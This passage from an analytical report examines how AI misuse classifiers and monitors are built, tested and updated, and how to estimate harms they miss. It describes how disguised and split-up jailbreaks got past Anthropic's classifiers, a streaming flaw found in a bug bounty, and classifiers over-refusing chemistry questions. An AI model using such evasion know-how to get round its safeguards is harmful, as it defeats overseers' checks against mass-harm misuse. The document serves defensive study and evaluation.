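Privacy also limits the method. Clio normally discards small groups and removes identifying details, although *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes ways to extract private information from this kind of summary. For safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum group size to find and act against individual accounts, and restricts the results to a few staff. It has also run a pilot in which three outside research groups studied aggregate data on Claude's use. Outsiders may ask questions the company hasn't thought of, but aggregate data is unlikely to contain the rare cases that matter most for catastrophic misuse.

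### Summarising one user's activity

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes a companion to Clio that examines individual users. Anthropic developed it for Claude's computer-use feature, where the same action can be innocent or harmful depending on the pattern of use. For example, a user who has Claude click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm to defraud advertisers.

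A language model first summarizes each exchange in a few hundred tokens, even if the original contains hundreds of thousands. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened as a result. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing specific exchanges. It also assigns a level of harm, which helps decide which reports people should review.

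The instructions list potential harms but also tell the model to flag anything plainly harmful that isn't on the list. Because of this, it flagged attempts to buy components and precursor chemicals for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. A monitor can therefore catch harms outside its written list if its instructions allow it to flag them.

Almost any language model would recognise buying materials for explosives as suspicious, which makes the example less impressive. The purchases probably came from testers, too, because Sumers and colleagues report that, apart from the activity of known red teamers, the most harmful behaviour they had seen was a small amount of advertising spam.

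Anthropic's reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. These are good results for known harms. But when a harm is unknown, the model has to summarise the exchange before anyone knows which details matter. A short summary of a long technical exchange could easily omit a temperature or an unusual ingredient that might be the only sign of danger.

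Sumers and colleagues also planned to use the method for cyber and CBRN risks, so that experts could study patterns of use and refine their understanding of the threat. Users would bring up subjects that nobody at the company had thought of, and experts would judge whether they were dangerous. The harms the experts identified could then be added to the constitution.

Traffic contains only what someone has already tried, and a developer sees only the part that passes through its own service. Some customers have agreements that prevent Anthropic from keeping their data, and an attacker can divide a project between several companies' models so that no company sees the whole plan. The first few attempts at spam or click fraud do little damage, and developers can learn from the many that follow. But with a weapon capable of mass harm, the first successful attempt may be the catastrophe, and the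 logs would record it too late for anyone to prevent it.

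## What does updating the constitution fix, and what does it cost?

After someone observes a failure, such as a missed harm, and works out its cause, the developer edits the constitution or generates more data under the existing categories, then retrains the classifier, resets its threshold and tests it on old failures. Sharma and colleagues advise updating the constitution regularly as evaluations expose weaknesses, but caution that they haven't rigorously validated all their practical advice.

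### Working out what went wrong

Suppose a tester gets an answer that the classifier should have stopped. If no category in the constitution covers the request, the harm was unwritten. If one does, the developer can search the training data for similar examples. The harm was unsampled if there are no close matches and unlearned if there are several. Retrying the request in plain words also helps. If the classifier flags the plain version, it can detect the content, and the problem is the disguise.

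| Cause of the miss | Would editing the constitution help? | Other repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten harm | Yes, by adding a category | Another safeguard, at least until retraining |
| Unsampled harm | Often, by adding a finer category that names the missing case | More varied examples under the existing category |
| Unlearned harm | Rarely | Harder examples, a larger classifier, a lower threshold or a different design |
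| Fault in the surrounding software | No | Correcting the software |

The last row covers faults like the one in Anthropic's bug bounty, where the system kept sending text after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Even for an unwritten harm, the developer has to decide how broad the new category should be. If a tester has obtained help with one overlooked chemical, a category that names only that chemical leaves closely related ones uncovered. A category for the whole class includes them, but they may still be unsampled in the training data, and the classifier may also block legitimate work on them.

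Retraining can also undo earlier repairs. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests, which rerun known attacks to check whether a new system has become vulnerable to one kind of jailbreak while improving overall. For example, a new version might stop 94% of 10,000 old attacks, up from 92%, while its rate on 500 of them that share a technique falls from 90% to 60%. The overall figure would hide that drop. Regression tests cover only failures that somebody has already found.

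### The cost in wrongful refusals

The prototype in Anthropic's bug bounty refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues later applied an improved method to the same CBRN constitution, and the resulting system had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. It also blocked more of the attacks recorded during the bug bounty, though those attacks had targeted the prototype.

Anthropic cut most of the refusals without giving up any category of harm. The improved method combined a much longer harmless list with new thresholds, more data and more ways of altering the examples, so we can't tell from the result how much each change contributed.

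The chemical-weapons classifiers used the same improved method with a narrower constitution and added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals over the unguarded model. The CBRN system's false-positive rate was more than four times that figure. This is the paper's closest indication of how much covering more kinds of harm increases refusals, but the comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things and the thresholds may also have differed.

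An average over all traffic also hides the larger effect on people who ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the chemical-weapons classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times their rate on general traffic. On graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA, the false-positive rate was 26.05%.

A new category is likely to follow the same pattern. If a developer added one for the misuse of pesticides, the overall refusal rate would barely change because few users ask about pesticides, but agronomists might find the model much less useful. A cap on refusals across all traffic wouldn't prevent this, so the developer would also need to test each new category on harmless questions from related fields.

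Sharma and colleagues found that, with robustness held constant, larger classifiers generally wrongly flagged fewer of the chemistry questions in GPQA and MMLU. They take this as a sign that the errors come mainly from limited understanding of technical material, which should improve with better models.

Adding harmless categories doesn't prevent every false positive either. *HaloGuard 2.0* distinguishes three kinds. A *boundary* false positive is a legitimate answer flagged because it is close to a forbidden subject, such as a defensive explanation of a software exploit. A *baseline* false positive is an ordinary answer flagged because of an incidental word, such as "shoot" in a discussion of photography. A *prompt-driven* false positive is a safe answer flagged because the prompt sounded harmful. Here the classifier reacts at or near the first token of the answer, and does so in the same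 way whether the model is refusing, teaching or helping with the harm.

Adding more harmless examples near the boundary didn't remove false positives caused by the prompt. Astroware had to pair safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, so that the prompt alone no longer predicted the label. This fix required no new entry on either of the constitution's lists.

### Evidence that additions to the harmful list work

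Sharma and colleagues describe a feedback loop that adds harmless categories to their constitution. Anthropic's August 2026 revision of its biology classifiers was also meant to let more through, and the company published a figure for the result.

There is much less evidence about updating the harmful list. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many more harms a classifier caught after they added a harmful category. Astroware's work on translated requests did include a repair loop, in which two fixes caused new errors, but it concerned the form of requests for harms already on the list.

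The removal experiment by Islam and Surdeanu gives some indirect evidence about what adding a category would do. Of the four topics they removed, including the topic in the training data clearly helped only for copyright violations. Adding a category may therefore help a lot when the harm is unlike anything already covered, and very little when similar harms are well represented. The experiment used everyday harms from an existing dataset, so the gain might be quite different for an overlooked weapon.

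The evidence is imbalanced partly because people complain when a classifier blocks their work, while someone who gets harmful help has no reason to report it. Developers can also publish a list of wrongly refused subjects with little risk, but describing a newly covered weapon would show attackers what to try on systems that haven't made the same fix. The lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that updates to catch more harmful content don't work, but it means outsiders have to take their effectiveness largely on trust.

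### A failure that no new category would mend

Cunningham and colleagues found disguised attacks against the 2025 system. Its constitution already covered the harms involved, but the attacks worked because the system judged prompts and answers separately.

Some disguised answers can be understood only alongside the prompt. An output classifier's score depends only on the answer. If the same answer is harmless after one prompt and harmful after another, both exchanges get the same score, so any threshold gets one of them wrong. More training examples can't solve this, because the classifier's input lacks the information that separates the two cases. Training it to flag such answers anyway would produce more false positives.

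The exchange classifier that replaced the two separate ones reads the prompt first, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the guarded model writes it. The researchers used their standard input classifier, trained on synthetic data from a CBRN constitution, to read whole exchanges, and didn't need a special training method.

This increased compute use by half, so they then built a two-stage version that used less, and finally one whose first stage is a linear probe on the guarded model's internal activations. The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight set questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

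| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

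The exchange classifier's rate of vulnerabilities was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, so the improvement is probably real. But the comparison is imperfect because the systems guarded different models and the researchers changed the questions and payments over time.

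Attackers also needed more time against the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' own estimates. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. In the bug bounty for the two-stage version, no single attack got answers to every question that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, though it faced only about a third as many queries as the two-stage version.

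The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the older design, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, it refused only 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than either of the two intermediate designs, but it uses much less compute. Most of the fall from 0.38% therefore seems to come from changes other than reading whole exchanges, probably including stricter limits on false positives.

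Disguises also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. The researchers find the gap between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop disguises that reduce accuracy less.

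### Changing what the classifier learns from an answer

The linear probe in the final system also needed a fix unrelated to the list of harms. Like the 2025 output classifier, the probe scores an answer token by token but is trained on labels for the whole text. A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that opening.

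Cunningham and colleagues first averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word couldn't trigger a flag. They then weighted the loss at each position t by:

w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(k)/τ), summed over all positions k

Here z(t) is the averaged score, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores (it isn't the classifier's threshold). With τ = 1 and scores of −3, 0 and 3 at three positions, the weights are about 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange low with almost no penalty, as long as it scores high once the harm appears. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets nearly all the weight, so it is penalised heavily.

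The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks were not in the training data. With refusals on WildChat held to 0.1%, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Both the averaging and the weighting contributed to this result. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so it hasn't removed the burden on specialists.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. On escalated exchanges, the final system weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Combining them should help with harms that the constitution covers but one of them failed to learn. However, both were trained on data generated from the same constitution, so a harm the constitution omits is missing from the training data of both.

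### Guards that read the policy as they run

Retraining takes time, and a harm can keep getting through until the retraining is finished. Some newer guards, including Shieldstral, avoid this delay by taking the written rules as input.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that work this way. They receive a policy and some content, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict and their reasoning. They are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. OpenAI often launches new models with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks in use. In some launches, this kind of safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power.

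*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, and *SingGuard* (2026), from the financial technology company Ant Group, describe guards with a built-in list of harms that operators can extend or narrow. Training such a guard requires examples whose correct label depends on the policy. A medical question, for instance, might be safe under a general policy but unsafe under one that forbids dosage advice. For SingGuard, the developers took existing examples, had language models edit the rules or write new ones, and then relabeled the examples under the changed rules.

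For content x and a policy P made up of rules r(1), …, r(n), SingGuard's most thorough mode checks the rules one by one:

verdict(x, P) = unsafe if x breaks at least one rule r(i), and safe otherwise

This makes it easy to see which rule led to a block, but the guard is also likely to label a harm safe if no rule covers it. The SingGuard paper acknowledges that "uncovered risks may still be labeled safe". The training examples include content that is unsafe under the original rules but safe under a changed policy. A guard that learns well from these examples may be less likely to catch an unlisted harm by its resemblance to other harms, much as Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers learned to pass requests about ransomware.

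Adding a broad rule against mass harm wouldn't fully solve this, because the guard would still have to recognise the danger unaided.

### How well they follow new rules

The SingGuard paper includes a test of 2,000 examples with rules that don't duplicate the built-in list. Some rules apply to the content and others are distractors. The general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B got 64.65% right, and SingGuard in its slow reasoning mode got 74.15%. Training helped, but the guard was still wrong about a quarter of the time. SingGuard had also trained on machine-written rules made in a similar way, so the test covers new rules of a familiar type. Shieldstral scored much higher on categories held out of its training, but on a different test with one hand-written question per category.

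OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a stricter test, in which a model had to give the correct answer under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of inputs, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 32.5% for the model that gpt-oss-safeguard was built from. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right only 48% of the time. But OpenAI used its own internal policies, and it doesn't present the result as a test of rules that were absent from the models' training.

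A dedicated classifier can still be the better choice for a difficult harm. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Sharma and colleagues compared trained classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they used as a classifier by giving it written instructions. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run, even when Sonnet could reason first or had 32 examples in its prompt.

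Reading a policy for every request also takes a lot of time and compute. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only what they select. This can bring the coverage gap back, because a new rule has no effect on content the classifiers don't pass on. The developer may also have to retrain the classifiers before the rule works.

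A policy-reading guard may be most useful as a stopgap. Somebody must still notice a missing harm, but the developer could then write a rule for it the same day and rely on the guard while generating data and retraining the main classifier.

### How much harm gets through before a repair

In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI added emotional reliance, in which a user becomes unhealthily dependent on a chatbot, to its standard safety tests. OpenAI changed a set of tests rather than a classifier's constitution, but the order of events is the same. People use a system, a harm becomes apparent, and the developer adds a category for it.

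A simple formula gives the number of harmful exchanges that get through in the meantime:

exposure = r × m × (t(notice) + t(repair))

Here r is the number of requests for the unlisted harm each week, m is the fraction the safeguards miss, t(notice) is the number of weeks before the developer notices, and t(repair) is the number of weeks the repair takes. Suppose there are 20 requests a week, the safeguards miss 70%, the developer notices after ten weeks, and retraining takes four. Then 20 × 0.7 × (10 + 4) = 196 harmful exchanges get through.

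If a policy-reading guard cuts the repair to one day and then works perfectly, the total falls to about 142. Halving the time to notice the problem while keeping the slow repair lowers it further, to 126. Faster repairs matter most when the developer finds problems quickly. If a harm takes years to recognise, saving a few weeks of retraining makes little difference. In that time, a widely used system can build up a very large exposure even if each conversation does little damage.

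For harms like spam or bad advice, this is still a tolerable way to learn, although retraining can't undo the earlier cases. It stops the model from giving an answer again, but anyone who already received the answer can keep it.

The formula counts exchanges, so it leaves out how bad each one is. Let k be the number of completed harms that must happen before anyone notices, n the number of further harms that happen during the repair, and H the damage from each. The total damage is:

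damage = H × (k + n)

A faster repair reduces n, and a perfect one brings it to zero. But if the developer learns about the gap only from a completed harm, k is at least 1, so the damage can't be less than H. H is small for a spam campaign. For a weapon that kills huge numbers of people, the first case is already a catastrophe, and even an immediate update to the constitution comes too late to prevent it.

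The only way to avoid that loss is to notice the gap before anyone completes the harm, so that k is zero. Red-teaming might reveal the gap, or a monitor might catch someone partway through. Sharma and colleagues' simplified weapons process has 50 steps, so a person who needs help with most of them would create many chances to spot the danger. But this gives the developer time only if a person or another safeguard can recognise one of those exchanges as dangerous before the category exists.

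## Can anyone measure how much remains uncovered?

Developers normally estimate how much harm a classifier misses by testing it on labelled examples. Like a search for gaps, this test can reveal a harm the constitution omits only if neither the examples nor the labels depend on the constitution.

### Tests built from the same list

Astroware bases its own test set on the same constitution as its training data, and also uses the constitution to decide whether a disputed label is correct. A harm the constitution doesn't list is therefore missing from the training data, the test questions and the scoring standard. As in the invented example of 1,000 harmful exchanges, the test result stays the same however many unlisted harms the classifier misses.

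Anthropic's red-teaming is partly circular too, even in how Cunningham and colleagues measured the effort put into it. They counted a participant's queries only if the classifier had refused more than 5% of them, to exclude people who were using the programme for something else. This makes sense for attacks on the eight set questions, which usually trigger some refusals. But a participant who explored harms outside the constitution might trigger hardly any, and the total would then leave out the work most likely to reveal a missing category.

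Public benchmarks avoid some of this circularity because other people chose the harms. Astroware tested its classifier on seven of them. The 0.8-billion-parameter version missed 9.5% of the prompts labelled harmful and flagged 4.3% of those labelled safe. Some of the missed prompts could involve harms that Astroware's constitution leaves out.

### How Astroware corrected its benchmark results

According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware reviewed 1,420 failures from two rounds of its English benchmark tests against its own constitution. It judged 731 (51.5%) to be benchmark mislabels and 648 to be genuine errors, and left 41 unresolved as too ambiguous.

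Astroware judged the benchmark's label wrong in 77% of the apparent missed harms but only 3% of the apparent wrongful flags. These percentages imply that it reviewed about 930 misses and 490 wrongful flags. Correcting the labels changed the smaller model's results as follows.

| Measure | With the benchmarks' labels | After Astroware's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts missed | 9.5% | 3.1% |
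| Harmless prompts flagged | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| F1 | 90.9 | 95.3 |

Several of the corrections are plainly right. They remove the benchmarks' "harmful" label from requests for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", a joke about men, a stand-up routine about women and a plan for world domination. The correction to a Spanish prompt about how to "stalk" photos on Facebook is more debatable. Astroware ruled the prompt safe because looking at public photos isn't illegal, but another company might reasonably treat it as a request for help with stalking.

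The size of the improvement is harder to check. Astroware reviewed 74% of the misses in the later round. If it reclassified 77% of those and still counted the rest as misses, the miss rate would fall to about 4.3%, not 3.1%. More complete reviews in the earlier round, or averaging across the benchmarks, might explain the difference.

Astroware calls the corrected rates conservative because it still counted ambiguous and unreviewed cases as failures. But it reviewed only prompts on which the classifier and the benchmark disagreed. If annotators often label harmless prompts as harmful, the classifier probably flagged some of those prompts too, and they still count as successes. The review also left out prompts that both the benchmark and the classifier treated as safe, which would include prompts about any harm missing from both lists.

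Using the constitution as the standard is the bigger problem. Suppose a benchmark includes a type of harm that Astroware never considered, and the classifier misses it. The benchmark's label is right, and the miss is evidence of a gap. But a reviewer who checks the prompt against the constitution will find no rule that covers it, call the label a mistake and record the miss as a correct decision. Such corrections can raise the score more when the constitution omits more harms.

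Astroware's catch-all category for general harm gives a reviewer who recognises a danger some room to object. None of the five examples in *HaloGuard 1.0* looks like an overlooked catastrophe, and most of the 731 corrections may well be sound. But a prompt marked as a "mislabel" may be harmless, or it may involve a type of harm that Astroware deliberately excluded or that nobody thought of. Astroware could ask reviewers who haven't read the constitution to judge the same prompts, then look for missing categories among the ones they consider harmful.

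### Estimating the share of new failures

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species a survey has missed. One of their tools, the Good–Turing estimator, uses the kinds that have turned up exactly once:

estimated share of future observations that will be a new kind = kinds seen exactly once / total observations

Suppose testers collect 200 independent failures of a classifier and sort them by type of harm. If 12 types appear only once, about 12/200, or 6%, of future failures should be of a type the testers have not seen.

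Hsu (2025) explains in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* why this works. We can remove each of the 200 failures in turn and check whether its type still appears among the other 199. This gives 200 tests of how often a failure is of a new type, and only the 12 failures whose types appear once count as new.

The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds whatever the true distribution of types. With N independent observations, the estimate GT and the true unseen share M satisfy the following with probability at least 1 − γ:

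|M − GT| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 200 failures and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 0.36, so the guarantee allows a true share as high as 42%. The actual error would usually be much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most five percentage points would take more than 10,000 failures. A good classifier doesn't produce many serious failures. Cunningham and colleagues recorded only 21 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 1.7 million red-teaming queries across four systems.

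Better formulas help only up to a point. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* describes a search procedure that fits an estimator to the sample. When there were at least as many observations as types, the resulting estimator had a smaller average squared error than Good–Turing in over 93% of runs. However, *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can reach a given relative accuracy for every possible distribution. Relative accuracy matters for rare catastrophes because an estimate off by a tenth of a percentage point can't distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

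A developer might also want to know how many types remain unseen, as well as how often they will occur. The Chao1 estimator uses the number of types seen once, f(1), and the number seen twice, f(2):

unseen types ≥ f(1)² / (2 × f(2))

If 12 types appear once and eight appear twice, there should be at least 144/16 = 9 unseen types. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which applies the method to catalogues of Gregorian chant, treats the result as a minimum, so the implied coverage is a maximum. Chao's estimator aims at the total number of types, including those that further sampling might not reach, so it isn't a forecast of what the next few tests will find. In a worked example in *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), it was too high for that purpose.

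All these figures depend on how finely the testers divide the failures. If they sorted 200 failures into Astroware's 29 areas of harm, few types would appear only once. Using Astroware's much narrower subcategories instead would produce many more such types, and the estimated unseen share would rise even though the classifier hadn't changed.

### Borrowing the method from software testing

Software testers have used this approach with fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs to find any that make other software fail. *STADS* (2018) treats each path an input takes through the software as a species and estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path.

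This gives testers a useful figure even when they haven't found any errors. An input that exposed an error would count as a new species, so the chance of an error can't be greater than the chance of discovering a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses Good–Turing to estimate an upper bound on the remaining risk. A developer whose red-teaming has found no successful attacks would like a similar bound.

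However, the bound applies only to inputs from the same generator. Suppose an automated attacker takes all its subjects from a constitution. As it runs, it repeats each subject until no type has been seen only once, and the estimated chance of finding something new falls towards zero. The developer could reasonably conclude that this attacker has little left to find, but the harms that the constitution omits are still uncovered because the attacker generates no inputs about them.

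### Comparing what two teams find

Capture–recapture starts from the overlap between two searches. If separate teams find a and b types of failure, with m in common, the estimated total is:

total = a × b / m

Suppose one team finds 40 types, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the other types, its 30 types are 30% of the total, so the total is about 100. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 types, so about 42 remain unseen.

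*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of this for computer code. A review team looks for security flaws but leaves them in place, and the quality-assurance team then searches the same code. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains how the method can help a company decide when to stop inspecting a document. If inspectors mostly find the same defects, they have probably missed few.

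That reasoning fails when the inspectors' findings overlap because they were looking for the same things. Suppose there are 100 types of failure, but both teams work from a list of only 60 of them. If they still find 40 and 30, and search independently within the list, they should have about 20 in common.

| | Independent search of all 100 types | Independent search of the same 60 |
|---|---|---|
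| Found by the first team | 40 | 40 |
| Found by the second team | 30 | 30 |
| Found by both | 12 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 60 |
| Estimated number unseen | 42 | 10 |
| True number unseen | 42 | 50 |

With the shared list, the teams find fewer types in total, yet the estimate makes their search look nearly complete because it correctly estimates how many types are on the list.

AI red teams could easily have this problem. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that red teams organise their attacks using detailed classifications of harms and risks. Two companies' teams could work separately and still search the same subjects because they started from the same published classification.

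Differences in difficulty cause a milder version of the same error. If some failures are easy to find, both teams will find them, and the large overlap will make the estimated total too low. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that allow for differences in how easy bugs are to find, in testers' skill, or in both. These models can correct for a type of failure that testers rarely find, but not for one they have no chance of finding, because it never appears in the data.

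The formula can also overestimate the total. If one team consists of chemists and the other of hackers, they might find only three of the same types, and the formula would give 400. Low overlap could also mean the searches were haphazard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reliable and reproducible results.

### When future failures don't resemble past ones

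Both methods rely on failures that somebody has recognised as failures. If testers receive dangerous instructions and mistake them for ordinary chemistry, the case is not counted. Both methods also treat every type of failure as equally serious.

Good–Turing also assumes that future failures will come from the same distribution as past ones. This might be roughly true of ordinary users who stumble on a gap. But an attacker who finds a gap can send every later request through it, so the testers' estimate of 6% would be a poor guide to how often the new type occurs.

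Anthropic has a related method that is meant to forecast rare risks before a model is released. The company says standard evaluations can't feasibly test for all the rarest risks. But a developer has to decide which behaviour to forecast, so this kind of method is better suited to known harms that seldom appear in tests than to harms nobody has identified.

### How complete are published lists of AI risks?

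Another way to judge a constitution is to ask how complete people's lists of hazards usually are. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects published classifications of risks from AI. Its March 2026 version sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm and loss of privacy.

The average framework covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and individual frameworks ranged from one to 20. Only 7% of the frameworks included risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% included the welfare of AI systems.

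Combining several lists would help most with the risks that many people already mention. If each framework had a one-third chance of covering a given subdomain, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of five frameworks chosen at random included it. For a risk that appears in only 7% of frameworks, the chance would be about 30%.

The MIT AI Risk Repository grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to over 1,700 by December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). Some of the added entries may not be new risks, because different frameworks can describe the same risk in different words.

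The average of eight out of 24 subdomains doesn't estimate how much a constitution covers, because many of the subdomains, such as unequal distribution of wealth and weak regulation, are problems a classifier couldn't prevent by blocking an answer. Some frameworks also concern only one type of AI, and other risks may have been left out on purpose. For catastrophic misuse, the subdomains are too broad to be much help. A single subdomain includes cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, so a framework could count as covering it while omitting an entire class of weapon.

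The 24 subdomains also come from existing lists. A danger that appears in none of the 74 documents isn't counted, so even a framework that covered all 24 might be incomplete.

### Two teams at the same clinic

A health care study tested this more directly by having separate groups look for hazards in the same service. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a London service that monitors patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. They ran two workshops on the same day with no shared participants, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer.

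One group spent two hours on a structured brainstorming method called SWIFT and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours on HFMEA, which examines how each step in a process could fail, and listed 72. Counting partial matches as half, the HFMEA group found 37% of the SWIFT group's risks, and the SWIFT group found 32% of the HFMEA group's. A version of the capture–recapture formula gave an estimate of 190 risks in total. The groups had found about 110 between them, which would leave roughly 80 that neither found.

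Some of the missing risks were serious. The HFMEA group gave 12 hazards its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. The SWIFT group had no full match for any of the 12 and a partial match for only five. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their own workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

The study also shows how a shared starting point can lead both groups to miss the same hazards. Both used one diagram of the clinic's tasks, which included only the parts of the service the clinic controlled. Earlier incident investigations had found serious problems in communication with other services, especially family doctors, but both lists largely omitted these. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the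 method, and then left it off the final list.

The estimate of 190 is therefore probably too low, because it can't account for areas that the diagram excluded from both searches. It is also rough, because when two of the researchers first compared the lists independently, they agreed only moderately on which risks matched. The groups were small, had never used these methods and had different amounts of time. But Potts and colleagues cite a study by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups used the same method on the same process, mapped it in similar ways and still had only a few risks in common.

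Software inspections have given similar figures. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found that inspections caught an average of 34% of defects. Results ranged from 8.5% to 92.7%, so the average is a poor predictor of how well any one inspection will do.

### Applying these figures to a constitution

The figures count different things and are probably close by coincidence, so they don't show that people typically find about a third of what they are looking for. A specialist who spends months writing rules about chemical weapons, with a treaty and decades of research to draw on, should do better than a group of newcomers in a two-hour workshop. A constitution can also cover many substances with one broad rule, whereas the clinic's groups had to name each risk.

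The share of hazards missing from a list is also not the same as the share of harm that gets past a classifier. It doesn't even give a value for p(unwritten), the share of harmful exchanges that fit no category, because the missing hazards might be rare or very common.

The studies justify treating any single team's list as incomplete, even when the team is confident and worked systematically. They also suggest that a second team will find more if it doesn't start from the first team's idea of what to examine. For a constitution, that means asking outside specialists a broad question, such as how someone could use a language model to cause mass harm, without showing them the existing categories.

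This could also give a developer a rough estimate of how much its own constitution covers. If the outside specialists list 30 serious harms and the constitution has a category for 24 of them, it covers 80% of their list. With only 30 harms, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 91%, and the estimate leaves out any harm that neither group thought of.

A developer could test the specialists as well. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes planting flaws in software to see how many the testers find. Similarly, the developer could choose 20 harms it already knows about, keep them secret, and count how many the specialists come up with independently. If they name 15, they have found 75% of the set, though their success rate with harms that everyone has overlooked is probably lower.

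## Are unanticipated catastrophes structurally invisible to these classifiers?

Asking outsiders to name missing harms helps only with harms that somebody can think of. For the rest, a pessimist could argue that a constitution-trained classifier must fail, however carefully its developers apply the method:

1. The harmful training examples come only from the categories on the list.
2. Training doesn't constrain how the classifier treats content unlike its examples.
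3. The test questions and red-teaming targets come from the same list.
4. So if a catastrophe is missing from the list, the classifier won't catch it, and its developers won't know.

The first premise is nearly true of both Anthropic's and Astroware's systems, and the third is true of most published tests.

The second premise could mean either that the classifier will treat an unlisted catastrophe as harmless, or only that the training data doesn't determine how the classifier will treat it. The mathematics supports only the second reading, which isn't enough to establish the conclusion.

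### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on requests about listed chemical and biological weapons and on ordinary science questions. At least two rules would fit the labels. Rule A flags help with a listed weapon, and rule B flags help with killing large numbers of people.

| Request | Training label | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing a listed nerve agent | Harmful | Flag | Flag |
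| Spreading a listed pathogen | Harmful | Flag | Flag |
| School chemistry homework | Harmless | Pass | Pass |
| The history of a weapons treaty | Harmless | Pass | Pass |
| Making an unlisted agent that could kill as many people | Not in the data | Pass | Flag |

The rules differ only on the last row. They agree on every training example, so they have the same training loss, and neither more examples of the same kinds nor a test set from the same categories would distinguish them.

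Some real training data favours rule A. Sharma and colleagues labelled serious harms outside chemistry as harmless, so training would probably penalise a classifier that followed rule B.

### The theorem on uncovered data

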